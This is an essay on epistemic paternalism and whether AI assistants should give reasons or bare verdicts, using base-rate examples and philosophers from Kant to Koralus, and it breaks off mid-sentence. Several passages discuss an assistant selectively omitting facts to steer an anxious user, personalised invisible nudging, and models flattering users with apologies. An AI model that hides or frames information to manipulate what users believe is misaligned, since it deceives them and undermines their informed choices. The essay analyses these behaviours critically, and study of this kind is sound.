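# Epistemic paternalism and user autonomy as grounds for AI reason-giving

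## What is the choice between a verdict and reasons?

An AI assistant often knows more than its user. It can then give a bare verdict, stating only its conclusion, or it can practise reason-giving, which means stating considerations that bear on whether the conclusion is true so that the user can weigh them. Philosophers debated the same choice for judges, doctors and teachers before chatbots existed. The debate is between the concern that people should believe what is true and the concern that they should think for themselves, and much of it depends on what the better-informed party does with its reasons.

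Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and a test for it catches 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who don't. A user who knows these figures tests positive and tells an AI assistant that their chance of having the condition must be 90%. The assistant disagrees and puts the chance at about 9%. If the assistant doesn't explain why, the user has only a verdict, and a baffling one, because the figure is a tenth of what they expected.

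The reason takes three more sentences. Of 1,000 people, ten have the condition, and the test flags nine of them. The other 990 are healthy, and the test flags about 89 of those as well. So 98 people get a positive result, and only nine of the 98 are ill, which is 9.2%. In the notation of probability theory the same sum is

P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.092.

The user's 90% answers a different question, namely how many ill people test positive.

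Experts make this mistake too. In *What are natural frequencies?*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2011) reports giving the problem, with the same three figures and breast cancer as the condition, to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them answered 80% to 90%, and another 19% answered 1%. By the end of the session 87% could work it out, because Gigerenzer had taught them to turn the percentages into counts of people. Counts also seemed to help the 577 medical students in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023). Before any training, 68% solved a problem stated in counts, and about a third solved one stated in probabilities. Even with counts, roughly a third got the answer wrong. The two problems also had different stories and numbers (one concerned a choir, the other poisonous mushrooms), so part of the difference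 may come from the problems rather than the format.

A reason is checkable for a particular user if that user can test, alone or with a tool, whether it is true and how it bears on the conclusion. The thousand imaginary people are a checkable reason for most users, who already accept the starting figures and need only count and do one division. A user who can't do the division may be able to check the reason with a calculator, or may not be able to check it at all.

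The count also carries information that the verdict lacks. Suppose the user has symptoms that indicate the condition in 10% of people who have them. Of 1,000 such people, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive, as do 81 of the 900 who are well. The chance of illness after a positive test is therefore about 53%. A user told only "about 9%" cannot tell from that figure that the chance depends on how common the condition is among people like them.

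In another case, the assistant correctly identifies early pancreatic cancer on a CT scan of the user's abdomen, and the user asks how it reached that conclusion. The assistant can mention a faint difference in tissue texture, but the user cannot tell whether the difference is there or whether it would indicate cancer. Such a system is plausible. The review *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* describes a 2022 study whose best classifier correctly identified 95% of scans taken before patients were diagnosed and 90% of scans from a comparison group. It also separated the two groups better than two radiologists did.

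In some cases specialists would be no better placed than the user. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that standard models can learn to predict a patient's race from medical images, although there is no known sign of race in those images that would be obvious to a human expert. Other networks predict smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, according to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. These are specialised classifiers, not conversational assistants, so an assistant that reads a scan and then discusses it is partly hypothetical.

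A user who followed the first example could ask how common the cancer is among people who are scanned. If it were one in a hundred, a scan reader with that classifier's success rates would flag nine or ten ill people and 99 healthy ones in every 1,000, so most of its alarms would be false. This helps the user decide how far to trust such readings in general, but it doesn't let them check the reading of this pancreas. Both examples involve an expertise gap, meaning a difference between the AI's reliability and the user's on the question at hand, but only the test result comes with a reason the user can check.

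### Four ways of handling reasons

An assistant that gives no reasons may have omitted them or refused to give them. If it replies "about 9%" and stops, it has omitted them. The user can get them by asking one more question, and someone who only wanted the figure may be glad of the short reply. If the user asks why and the assistant declines to explain, or repeats the number more firmly, it has refused, and the user has to take the figure on trust or look elsewhere.

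Selective reason-giving is harder to notice, because the user does receive reasons. Suppose the assistant judges that a user is anxious and will overreact to any talk of illness. It explains the 89 false alarms but leaves out that the positive result has raised the chance of illness from 1% to 9%, which might well send a person back to the doctor. Every statement in the reply is true and the user can check each one, but the user cannot check what was left out. All explanations leave things out, and an assistant does not wrong the user by skipping the history of Bayes's rule. It does wrong the user when it leaves something out because it would have changed the user's mind.

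An assistant that gives its reasons in full has to include what limits its conclusion as well as what supports it. For the test result, that means the count, the assumption that this user is no more likely than anyone else to have the condition, and where the three percentages come from. In the scan case, even the fullest answer may contain nothing the user could check. The assistant is then withholding nothing, though its reply may look much like a refusal to the user.

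### Paternalism about belief

Whether an omission is considerate or high-handed depends partly on its motive, and philosophers have terms for this. Elizabeth Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* describes paternalism as limiting people's free choices, without their consent, to promote their best interests, as seatbelt laws do. Epistemic paternalism aims to improve what people believe or understand, whereas seatbelt laws aim to change what they do.

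The usual starting point is the account that Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gave in 2013. As Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, sets it out, one party treats another in an epistemically paternalistic way by doing something, or omitting to do it, when three conditions hold together:

1. Interference: the act or omission interferes with the other's freedom to conduct inquiry in whatever way they see fit.
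2. Non-consultation: the first party does not consult the other about whether to interfere in this way.
3. Improvement: the first party does it for the purpose of making the other epistemically better off.

The third condition concerns the purpose of an interference, so one that fails to improve anyone's beliefs can still be paternalistic. The second condition does not require that the person would have objected. These conditions define epistemic paternalism but do not settle whether it is ever right. Its defenders add further requirements for it to be justified.

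These conditions separate paternalistic ways of handling reasons from the others fairly well. An assistant that omits the count to keep its reply short is not trying to improve the user's beliefs, so it fails the third condition. One that refuses to explain because its maker wants to protect a trade secret is not paternalistic either, though it may be wrong for other reasons. But an assistant that refuses because an explanation would only confuse the user meets all three conditions, as does one that hides the ninefold rise to keep an anxious user from drawing a mistaken conclusion. It is harder to classify an assistant that omits its reasons because they would confuse the user, but would supply them if asked. Its motive is paternalistic, but it is unclear how much it interferes with. Jackson's preferred definition would help here because it requires the interference to be intentional and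 significant. She adds this requirement because people constantly withhold evidence from almost everyone around them, and this does not make them all paternalists. She admits that "significant" is not yet precise.

Jackson also finds the second condition too weak. Someone who asks whether you want the interference, hears you say no and goes ahead anyway has consulted you, yet the act still looks paternalistic. She therefore proposes replacing the condition with a lack of consent. Croce reads the original condition more generously, as covering anyone who knows what the other person wants and disregards it. On either view, an assistant that asks "would you like the reasoning?" and then ignores the answer still meets the condition.

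Alvin Goldman, whose 1991 work began the philosophical discussion, defined epistemic paternalism more narrowly. On his definition, someone who controls the evidence that will reach another person may sometimes withhold part of it if that makes the person more likely to believe the truth, as when a judge keeps a defendant's criminal record from a jury. This covers an assistant that withholds the count, but it leaves out other ways of steering that Jackson thinks should also count as epistemic paternalism, such as choosing the order in which evidence arrives or emphasizing one consideration over the rest. An assistant could give our user every relevant fact about the test and still calm them by opening with the 89 false positives, or alarm them by opening with the ninefold rise.

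Epistemic autonomy is a person's control over their own inquiry and beliefs. It is compatible with relying on others, as when someone makes an informed decision to take a radiologist's word. An epistemic authority for a person is a source in a much better position than that person to judge questions in some domain, so an assistant may be an authority on test results for our user but not for Gigerenzer. Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace the person's own reasons altogether. That view is disputed, as is how much weight the verdict should carry.

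Veritism is the view that inquiry should be judged by how much true belief it produces and how much false belief it avoids. In the test example, if the bare verdict and the count both leave the user believing "about 9%", a veritist who considers only that belief has no reason to prefer either. The veritist may still prefer the count because it will help the user with the next test result. Croce, who thinks the purely veritistic measure is too narrow, would also value the user's better understanding and any improvement in their intellectual habits.

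### What assistants do when a user disagrees

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 language models respond when a user thinks their answer is wrong, as in our first example. (They use "epistemic authority" for a model's claim to knowledge, competence or the right to advise, which is different from actually being better placed to judge.) They wrote 210 questions in seven domains, including health, law and history, split equally between questions of fact, requests for explanation and requests for advice. Each model answered, then received a scripted objection. Some objections attacked the claim itself ("That's completely false"), others its evidence, the model's competence or its right to advise, and each came in mild, medium and strong versions. This gave 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies across the 14 models. Another language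 model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each reply.

The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies. They softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. In 55.9% of replies they gave logical or causal reasoning, and in 12.0% they named a source. In the remaining 32.1% they either asserted a position without support or appealed to authority in general terms.

In one published example, a user told a model that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall did not seem correct. The model said the user was right, apologised for the error and repeated that the Wall fell in 1989. Another model stood by its claim that oxygen has atomic number 8 and added that any periodic table would confirm it, a reason the user could easily check. A third responded to an objection to its migraine advice by dropping the advice and recommending a doctor, without giving a reason for or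 against the advice. Such referrals were common where a recognised profession exists. Models deferred to an outside expert or source in 57.3% of replies on health advice and 49.4% on legal advice, compared with 5.7% on questions of fact.

Models validated the user in 85% of replies, with an apology, praise or some expression of agreement, but this gave the user little information. Of the replies with an explicit apology, 58.7% kept the original claim. Models also differed widely from one another. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave bare assertions 46.9 percentage points more often than the average, while Grok 4.1 named evidence 50 points more often. These differences did not follow the models' capability, which suggests that how a model was trained matters more here than how much it knows.

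These figures call for some caution. The objections came from templates that ignored what the model had said, so they could flatly contradict a correct answer. They usually did so on questions of fact, where about 96% of the first answers were right. Real users have reasons for objecting and keep objecting, whereas each of these conversations ended after one challenge. The labels are also rough. Llama's label for the type of support matched a human annotator's in 79.7% of 320 sampled replies, and two human annotators agreed with each other in only 70% of a smaller sample. The models are already dated too. The newest of the 14 include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Alnasser and colleagues used later versions, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, to check the factual answers.

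The label "reasoning" is the study's weakest point on the choice between verdicts and reasons, because it records whether a reply contained an account, not whether the user could test it. One question in the study is how insulin resistance develops. A sound causal answer would count as reasoning, but most people who asked the question could check that answer only about as well as they could check the scan.

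## What is wrong with telling people the answer without the reasons?

The answer "about 9%" is true, and a user who believes it is better informed than one who still believes 90%, so anything wrong with giving the figure alone must be something other than misinforming the user. Philosophers have offered three explanations: that an answer without reasons fails to respect the user, that a user who accepts it has not made a judgement of their own, and that nobody can do much with a conclusion they don't understand. People often confuse these explanations, but they start from different premises, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

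### Respect

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant defines minority as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He describes people who stay minors all their lives because it is comfortable. They have "a book that understands for me", a spiritual adviser to be their conscience and a doctor to decide their regimen, and they need not think as long as they can pay. Kant says their guardians prolong this minority by confining them to a walking cart, the frame in which infants learned to walk, and warning them that walking alone is dangerous, although they would learn after a few falls.

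Kant's complaint about the book applies to only some users of an AI assistant. He says minority is a person's own fault only when it comes from a lack of courage and resolution, not from a lack of understanding. A user who could follow the count of 1,000 people but can't be bothered may fit his description, but the user with the CT scan does not, because courage will not let them see the texture of a pancreas. Kant also allows people to postpone enlightenment for themselves, for a time, and he draws his main examples from religion, where he thinks minority does the most harm. He blames the guardians for stopping people from trying to walk, which is closer to an assistant that refuses to explain than to one that gives a short answer.

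T. M. Scanlon gave the thought a more exact form in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). His subject was what a government may forbid people to say. He held that two harms cannot justify a ban: that listeners come to believe something false, and that they do harm because what they heard convinced them it was worth doing. A course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare sets out his premises, and with the conclusion he drew from them the argument runs:

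1. A government is legitimate only if citizens can recognise its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous, rational agents.
2. Autonomous agents must see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing competing reasons for action.
3. People who see themselves that way could not let the government protect them from false beliefs by restricting what others may say.

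Critics have attacked the third step of Scanlon's argument. Stephen Darwall, in the review essay *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, asks why an autonomous person could not accept such restrictions when they would do more good overall. Someone might think the matter through, become a utilitarian and vote for the restrictions, and it is hard to see where they stopped using their own judgement. Scanlon, in *Comment on Baker's Autonomy and Free Speech*, says he came to think his theory was mistaken in important respects, though he still prefers theories of free speech based on autonomy to those based on democracy. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, still draws on the 1972 paper to defend wide tolerance of speech, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. Goldman rejected the argument's conclusion, arguing that jurors and scientists sometimes reason better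 when someone keeps evidence from them.

Even if the third step holds, the argument doesn't apply to most assistants. *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell 2020) reports that Scanlon's approach seems limited to what governments do to restrict citizens' speech. An assistant that withholds its own reasons doesn't silence anyone, and it doesn't interfere with anyone in Godfrey-Smith's sense, which covers only attempts to coerce or constrain. But he adds that communication also has a receiving side, and that enough interference there can make speaking pointless. If a user asks for a summary of what doctors have written about screening, and the assistant leaves out the dissenting articles because it predicts that they would mislead, it keeps other people's reasons from the user, which is much closer to the case Scanlon had in mind.

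The claim that paternalism insults people applies to private individuals as well as governments. *Recent Work on Paternalism*, by Jessica Begon, reviews its two best-known versions. For Seana Shiffrin, you act paternalistically when you substitute your judgement for someone else's, believing yours is better, on a matter that concerns their interests or is properly theirs to control. This doesn't require coercion. If you refuse to help a friend put up shelves because you think they ought to learn carpentry and won't without a push, you show the same distrust of their judgement. Jonathan Quong's version requires an attempt to benefit someone, motivated by a negative judgement of their ability to decide well even with the relevant information. The judgement must be about their practical reasoning, willpower or management of their emotions, and not merely that they are blamelessly ignorant.

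Under Quong's definition of paternalism, telling a user that 90% is wrong is not insulting, since the user may not know how to combine the figures. An assistant that hides the rise from 1% to 9% because it expects the user to panic is clearly paternalistic.

This distrust may not be an insult. Peter de Marneffe, whose objections Begon also sets out, points out that governments substitute their judgement for ours whenever they set a speed limit, and that expecting someone to go wrong implies only that they are as fallible as everyone else. Andrew Cohen, reviewing Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest*, reports a similar objection from Hanna: supervisors demand drafts from capable adult students, and hardly anyone now feels insulted by seat-belt laws, if they ever did. David Enoch answers, again in Begon's review, that it is not disrespectful to believe what the evidence strongly indicates about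 someone's reasoning, but their autonomy is a reason not to act on that belief. If most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists misjudged the test result, an assistant has good grounds to expect a lay user to do so. On Enoch's view, it may expect this but may not let the expectation decide whether the user gets the count.

Cohen describes a person who would rather be free to fail by her own decisions than do well under someone else's management. She does not think a gain in her welfare justifies interfering without her consent. Her view seems reasonable, but so does that of a user who would like some protection from alarming half-truths. Respecting them both therefore cannot mean giving them the same reply.

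These accounts also place the insult in a motive, and it is unclear whether a language model has motives of the relevant kind. Begon mentions one way around this, which is Nicholas Cornell's proposal to identify paternalism by what an act expresses. A developer who instructs a model to withhold certain explanations because users would misread them does have a motive in the ordinary sense, but most short answers don't result from such an instruction. The respect argument is weakest where it infers distrust from the absence of reasons.

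### Agency

Someone can treat you with respect and still leave you without a judgement of your own. In *Epistemic Agency* (2013), Catherine Elgin borrows from Kant's ethics the idea of a community whose members make the laws that bind them. She argues that people who inquire should likewise think of themselves as making the rules, methods and standards that bind their inquiry. They are then responsible for what they believe, and they owe one another reasons that others could respect. On this view, a person judges responsibly only if they are the source of their own conclusion. A user who repeats "about 9%" can say where the figure came from, but can give a colleague nothing to assess except the assistant's reliability.

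*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) applies the same idea of ownership to AI. Koralus worries that AI will steer its users, as a nudge does. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice that makes one option likelier without removing any, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea with Richard Thaler, holds that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that many equivalent presentations produce roughly the same choices, and that calling every unplanned circumstance a nudge is like calling the uncharted Amazon a garden. The dispute applies to any explanation. An assistant has to open with either the false alarms or the ninefold rise, but that doesn't mean it has to choose its opening for the effect on the user.

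Koralus thinks nudging becomes far more dangerous at the scale of AI. Everyone can see a warning label on a soft drink and complain about it. But if an assistant frames each decision differently for each person, people lose the shared experience that would let them notice and object.

Koralus's alternative starts from a stock example in philosophy. Some people think that knowledge is justified true belief. When asked about a person who reads the time from a stopped watch that happens to be right, most of them will say that this person doesn't know the time, and will then revise their view of knowledge. Someone else raised the question, but the revised view is their own because they reached it through their own judgement. Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "about questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever of the appropriate questions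 the person went on to consider. An AI that served this goal would act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that the student has considered the main questions but doesn't push an answer. A novice may finish the course without knowing what the tutor thinks. With the test result, such an assistant might ask how many people in 1,000 have the condition and how many of the healthy ones would test positive, then leave the division to the user.

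Koralus reports no trial of this design, and questions can steer people as well as statements can. He acknowledges that the tutor's own opinion guides which questions come up. He also concedes that a sophist can look like a philosopher, so he requires the questioner to aim at equilibrium too, but a user cannot see that aim. Philosophy is a favourable example because tutor and student may reach different conclusions without either having failed. A user who reasons their own way to an answer of 90% and keeps it through several rounds of questions is still wrong if the correct answer is different.

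The deeper difficulty is that, on Koralus's own account, owning a judgement doesn't require having gone through the reasons for it. He says that people can be in equilibrium without having considered any questions. If you have stocked your fridge with care, for example, you can eat what is in it without reviewing your diet, because your choice would survive the review. A user who takes "about 9%" from a reliable assistant, and who would keep the belief after working through the count, seems to be in the same position. So the agency argument has a gap between requiring that a judgement could stand up to questions and requiring that the person has already asked them. Elgin's demand for reasons that others can respect comes closer to the second, stronger requirement, but much ordinary knowledge would fail it.

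### Understanding

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and begins to suspect that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why includes being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Eleanor could not say whether her new belief covers oysters, or answer a farmer who disagreed with her.

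The same applies to the test result. A user whose symptoms raise the starting chance can redo the count if they were shown it. If they were given only the answer, they will keep saying 9%, unaware that the figure no longer applies to them.

Koralus uses pensions to illustrate this on the scale of a generation. Until the 1990s, employees in Europe and the United States commonly had final-salary pensions, so accepting what the employer offered without much thought was a sensible habit. When the schemes changed, the same habit became costly. He suggests that the old schemes had probably left people less able to adapt, since they had never had to think about retirement. He offers this as an illustration, without measurements, and experiments are also needed to establish whether people who rely on AI lose skill.

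The argument is therefore that understanding consists in certain abilities, that a bare verdict doesn't supply them, and that people have reason to want them. The last claim is true only some of the time. A passenger doesn't need to understand why the train leaves from platform 4. Hills's own case for understanding relies on features of morality, such as the importance of acting for the right reasons and of being able to justify yourself to people your actions affect, so it doesn't carry over to every question someone might ask an assistant. A person who will take one such test in a lifetime also has less use for the method than a nurse has.

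A defender of bare verdicts can also say that users can ask the assistant again when circumstances change. This works if the user knows that something relevant has changed, but the user with symptoms doesn't know that symptoms affect the calculation. The assistant could prevent that mistake without giving a reason by stating the limits of its verdict, as in "about 9%, if you have no symptoms". Some of the practical benefit of understanding is therefore easier to provide than understanding itself. Reasons also don't guarantee understanding, since some of the medical students in Feufel and colleagues' study failed even the easier problem.

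### Taking someone's word for it

Most of what anyone knows came from other people, so a person who kept their independence by taking nobody's word for anything would know very little. John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have established its result alone. If knowing something means having the reasons for it, then perhaps no one knows what the paper reports. Hardwig thinks it more sensible to accept either that people can know things through evidence that others hold or that the knowledge belongs to the group. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), says that deference is proper, roughly, when you recognise that the speaker is better placed than you to judge the matter.

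This is a serious reply to the agency argument, since "a reliable source told me" is a reason that colleagues can respect. It is weaker against the understanding argument, because Hills already accepts that Eleanor knows. Fricker's second condition also raises a problem for bare verdicts, because the user who is sure of 90% seems to have good reason to think the assistant has made a mistake. The count is useful here because it shows the user that the assistant is better placed to know, which has little to do with thinking for oneself.

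Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) goes further and answers the respect argument. If I show you a photograph, I give you evidence whose strength doesn't depend on my intentions. If I tell you something, I take responsibility for its being true and offer you that as a reason to believe me, which you are free to accept or decline. On this view, telling someone something without argument can be a way of respecting them, because the speaker becomes answerable to them. Insisting on evidence can even be a slight, as when a friend tells you where they were last night and you ask for proof.

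An AI's verdict is worded like an assurance of this kind, but the model ordinarily has nothing at stake that carries over from one conversation to the next. A person who gives their word can lose something by it, such as credit, a friendship or a licence to practise. The models that Alnasser and colleagues tested often apologised for a claim but continued to make it. That may be polite, but it isn't how people take responsibility for a statement.

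A company can take responsibility for a statement where a model can't. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him. The company was therefore responsible for what its chatbot said, at least about its own fares. Providers of general-purpose assistants, however, tend to warn users to check important answers, which comes close to declining to give any assurance.

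That makes the AI's verdict seem more like an instrument reading. Giving someone a thermometer reading without reasons isn't disrespectful, but people trust a thermometer because of its record. So a user who can't have the reasons for the AI's verdict still needs reasons to trust the AI.

### Scaffolding

Another reply challenges the idea of autonomy behind all three arguments. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, compare medical consent with buying a house. A buyer looks at property websites, talks to relatives who have bought before and takes legal advice, and no one thinks this makes the decision any less the buyer's own. Medical consent, by contrast, often rests on one conversation with a doctor. In earlier work, Wilkinson and Levy argued that decisions always depend on this kind of support, or "scaffolding", and that it is part of autonomy itself. With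 Allen, they propose language models as a new form of scaffolding.

The proposed consent procedure has four stages. First, a doctor discusses the patient's goals. The patient then talks with a consent application at home for as long as they like, and asks questions they might have thought too trivial for a busy clinic. During this conversation, the model can also help the patient make their values more precise, for instance by showing how each treatment would fit with what they have said matters to them. The application then produces a report that lists the patient's questions and any signs of misunderstanding. Finally, the doctor reads the report, discusses whatever remains unclear and confirms consent.

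Constantly checking such a system would defeat its purpose, but Allen and colleagues argue that patients can use it responsibly without doing so. Their reason is that people don't check every memory but do notice when one feels wrong, and experienced users could come to notice doubtful outputs in the same way. This is the least secure part of their proposal. A patient may sense that a memory is hazy, but a fluent, mistaken account of surgical risk need not feel wrong.

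Scaffolding is a good answer to anyone who thinks an autonomous person must reason alone. But it is a poor defence of giving answers without reasons, because nearly all the supports listed are explanations, questions and comparisons. The system gives patients more reasons than they get now. A doctor also confirms their consent at the end and can be held responsible for it, which restores some of the assurance that the model can't give. Allen and colleagues still disagree with Kant, who expected people to leave the walking cart behind, because they think everyone goes on needing some kind of support.

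### A right to explanation

People may have a right to reasons. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases such a right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People subject to an institution's decisions need to know how it makes them, both to do better under its rules and to object when it gets something wrong. If a benefits office's software cuts a claimant's payment without explanation, she can't tell whether to correct an entry, send in a document or appeal. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that power is legitimate only if members of the community can determine that those who hold it are using it properly. Officials who rely on computers therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the person concerned.

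Both arguments depend on features of the benefits office that most advice lacks. The claimant can't take her claim elsewhere, and her payment falls whether or not she believes the software was right. A user who reads "about 9%" can ignore it, ask a doctor or put the question to a different assistant, and nothing happens until they act. They may be worse off without the count, but nobody has exercised power over them that they need to check. Scanlon's first premise has the same limit, since it concerns those who claim authority over citizens.

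The boundary shifts when an institution acts on the assistant's output. If a hospital uses the assistant's reading of a scan to decide who gets a biopsy, the hospital owes the patient an explanation. The boundary may also shift when one company's assistant answers a large share of a population's questions, which is where Koralus's worry about invisible, personalised steering applies. Lazar's argument would then require an account of the company's policy, so that the public could find out, for example, that the assistant plays down risks to users it classes as anxious. It would not give each user a right to the reasons behind each answer.

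### Which replies the arguments rule out

The arguments disagree about when it is acceptable to leave out reasons, refuse to give them, select among them, or give them in full. Under the right to explanation, anyone who holds power over the user may leave reasons out if they provide them on request, but may not refuse to give them or give only a selection. This right has little bearing on an assistant that only advises.

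According to the respect argument, the selective account is the worst of the four. The assistant hides the ninefold rise because it judges that the user will handle it badly, and the user never learns that there was anything to object to. Refusal based on the same judgement is just as bad, except that it is done openly. The short answer is acceptable as long as the user can get the rest by asking one more question.

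The agency argument also counts against the selective account. Koralus's test is whether a judgement would survive learning what was left out, and a user who learned this might well change their mind. A refusal prevents further questions, but that doesn't show that the verdict would not survive them. Omitting the reasons passes Koralus's test if the figure is sound, but fails Elgin's if the user goes on to assert the figure and can't support it. Koralus would have a reservation even about the full account, because the tutor he describes holds back the conclusion and lets the student find it. Someone who asked a plain question may find this paternalistic too.

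The understanding argument is the only one that counts against the short answer whatever the assistant's motive, provided that the user is likely to meet the question again. On this argument, omitting the count is no better than refusing to give it if the user ends up without it. The argument gives no objection in the scan case, because even the full account would leave the user unable to explain or extend anything. It also implies that the selective account is better than an honest "about 9%". A user who has heard about the 89 false alarms has most of the sum and could redo it for a different condition, even though the assistant chose those facts to keep them calm. On the respect argument, the honest "about 9%" is better.

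## Can it be right to withhold reasons because people reason badly?

In Goldman's jury example, the judge withholds the defendant's criminal record under the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Judges may also exclude hearsay and evidence of the defendant's character, partly because jurors may give them too much weight. Goldman based his 1991 case for epistemic paternalism on these rules. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes Goldman's claim that the rules protect jurors "from their own 'folly'", much as parents keep dangerous toys from children.

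Goldman argues that keeping relevant evidence from jurors can help them reach the truth, leaving aside questions of rights. Rules that do this conflict with the principle that anyone who controls the evidence reaching another person should share everything relevant when doing so is easy. That principle seems to follow from a view most philosophers hold, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have and collect more when it takes almost no effort. Goldman rejects the principle because a judge has to predict what actual jurors will do. If they will treat a ten-year-old burglary conviction as near proof that the defendant burgled this house, they may reach the truth more often without hearing about it. Jurors can't easily arrange this for themselves, because they would have to see the evidence to know that they should ignore it.

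As a veritist, Goldman asks when hiding evidence leads to more true belief. His argument therefore depends on how people respond to particular kinds of evidence, and he does not conclude that hiding evidence is generally a good idea.

The courtroom also differs from an assistant's conversation with a user. Pritchard notes that the rules mainly benefit defendants, who could go to prison because of a juror's mistake. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, calls such paternalism indirect because it restricts one person for the sake of another. A user who misjudges a study mostly harms themselves. Jurors also know that such rules exist, and lawyers for both sides can argue about what the judge should exclude, but usually nobody contests an assistant's decision to leave a study out of its answer.

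### A misread study

Take a user who thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain supplement improves memory, and suppose that 20% is sensible given everything the user knows. The assistant also knows of one small study in the supplement's favour, which is genuine but weak. Bayes's rule, written in terms of odds, gives the amount by which the study should move the user:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of this result if it is false)

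The user starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the supplement works, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the study's result was twice as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. The odds should then become 2 to 4, a chance of 33%. But the user is impressed by a published study and treats the result as ten times as likely, so their odds become 10 to 4, a chance of 71%. If the assistant never mentions the study, the user stays at 20%.

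So the user is 13 percentage points from the right figure without the study and 38 points from it after misreading the study. Whether 20% is also closer to the truth takes a little more care. The supplement either works or doesn't, and if it works, 71% is the better belief to have. The case for withholding is about many claims with evidence like this, of which roughly one in three would be true. A common way to score beliefs is to count truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, square the gap between the belief and the truth, and take the average, so that a low score is good. For a belief of strength b, the average is

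(1/3) × (1 − b)² + (2/3) × b²

This comes to 0.240 for a user who never hears of the study, 0.367 for one who misreads it, and 0.222 for one who gives it the right weight. Lower is better, so withholding the study is better than showing it without comment, and explaining how much weight it deserves is better than either.

If a failed explanation leaves the user at 71%, explaining must succeed about 88% of the time to beat withholding on the squared score, or 65% of the time if we measure plain distance from 33%. These fairly high thresholds are the best argument for hiding the study. But an explanation may partly work. A user who triples the odds instead of doubling them ends up at 43%, which is still closer to 33% than 20% is. Withholding is better only when the user would multiply the odds by more than 3.5.

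The assistant could also ask less of the user by saying that one small study supports the supplement, that it has already counted this study, and that it puts the chance at about a third. The user then knows that the study exists and can look it up, but doesn't have to weigh it. So anyone defending the choice to hide the study has to show that an explanation and this shorter reply would each fail or have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. That could be true in an emergency, or for a user who will read only one line.

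### Why people turn down help

Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book, *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence*, gives a reason to expect help to fail when people are free to refuse it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are prone to cognitive biases, so they often reason badly.
2. Advice and reasoning aids could make them more accurate.
3. People overestimate their own reasoning. They see why others need such help, but not why they need it themselves.
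4. They will therefore tend not to take it up voluntarily.
5. So if people are to reason better, someone will sometimes have to interfere with their inquiry without their consent, and doing so is sometimes right.

Psychologists call the tendency in the third step the bias blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that people often rate themselves as less susceptible to common biases than others are, and it tests three explanations. According to one, the people who show this tendency most strongly really are less biased than others. If that were correct, some of those who turn down help would be right to think they are less biased.

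Another of Ahlstrom-Vij's papers supports the fourth step. *Esoteric Reliabilism* argues that empirical results suggest people who are committed to forming beliefs reliably become overconfident and second-guess rules of thumb that work well. Wanting to be accurate can therefore make someone worse at using a good tool. The same reasoning underlies an example Croce discusses, in which a health department requires doctors to use statistical models for diagnosis because they would otherwise overrate their own clinical judgement. A doctor who may overrule the model whenever they feel sure will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

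The argument is stronger for the doctors than for someone talking to an assistant. That user has already chosen to use an aid, which, according to the fourth step, people tend not to do. They may still reject its answer, as the user who was sure of 90% might. But the argument would then support getting them to take the answer seriously, and hiding a study doesn't obviously do this. It also leaves them with less to go on, unlike the doctors' model, which gives the doctors more.

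The third step also applies to whoever does the interfering. If people in general overrate their own reasoning, then a developer who decides which studies users can handle probably does too, including their judgement of when users need managing. Ahlstrom-Vij can answer that an institution can test its policies more easily than a person can test their own hunches. This is a good answer, but it works only for institutions that run the tests.

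### Two conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't think a well-meant interference is always right. He imagines a government that controls the media and schools so completely that it can make everyone use the most reliable methods and can remove anything misleading. People might believe many more truths under such a government, and there would still be strong reasons not to give it that power. He therefore sets two conditions, which Bullock and Croce both examine, and holds that an interference that meets both is justified:

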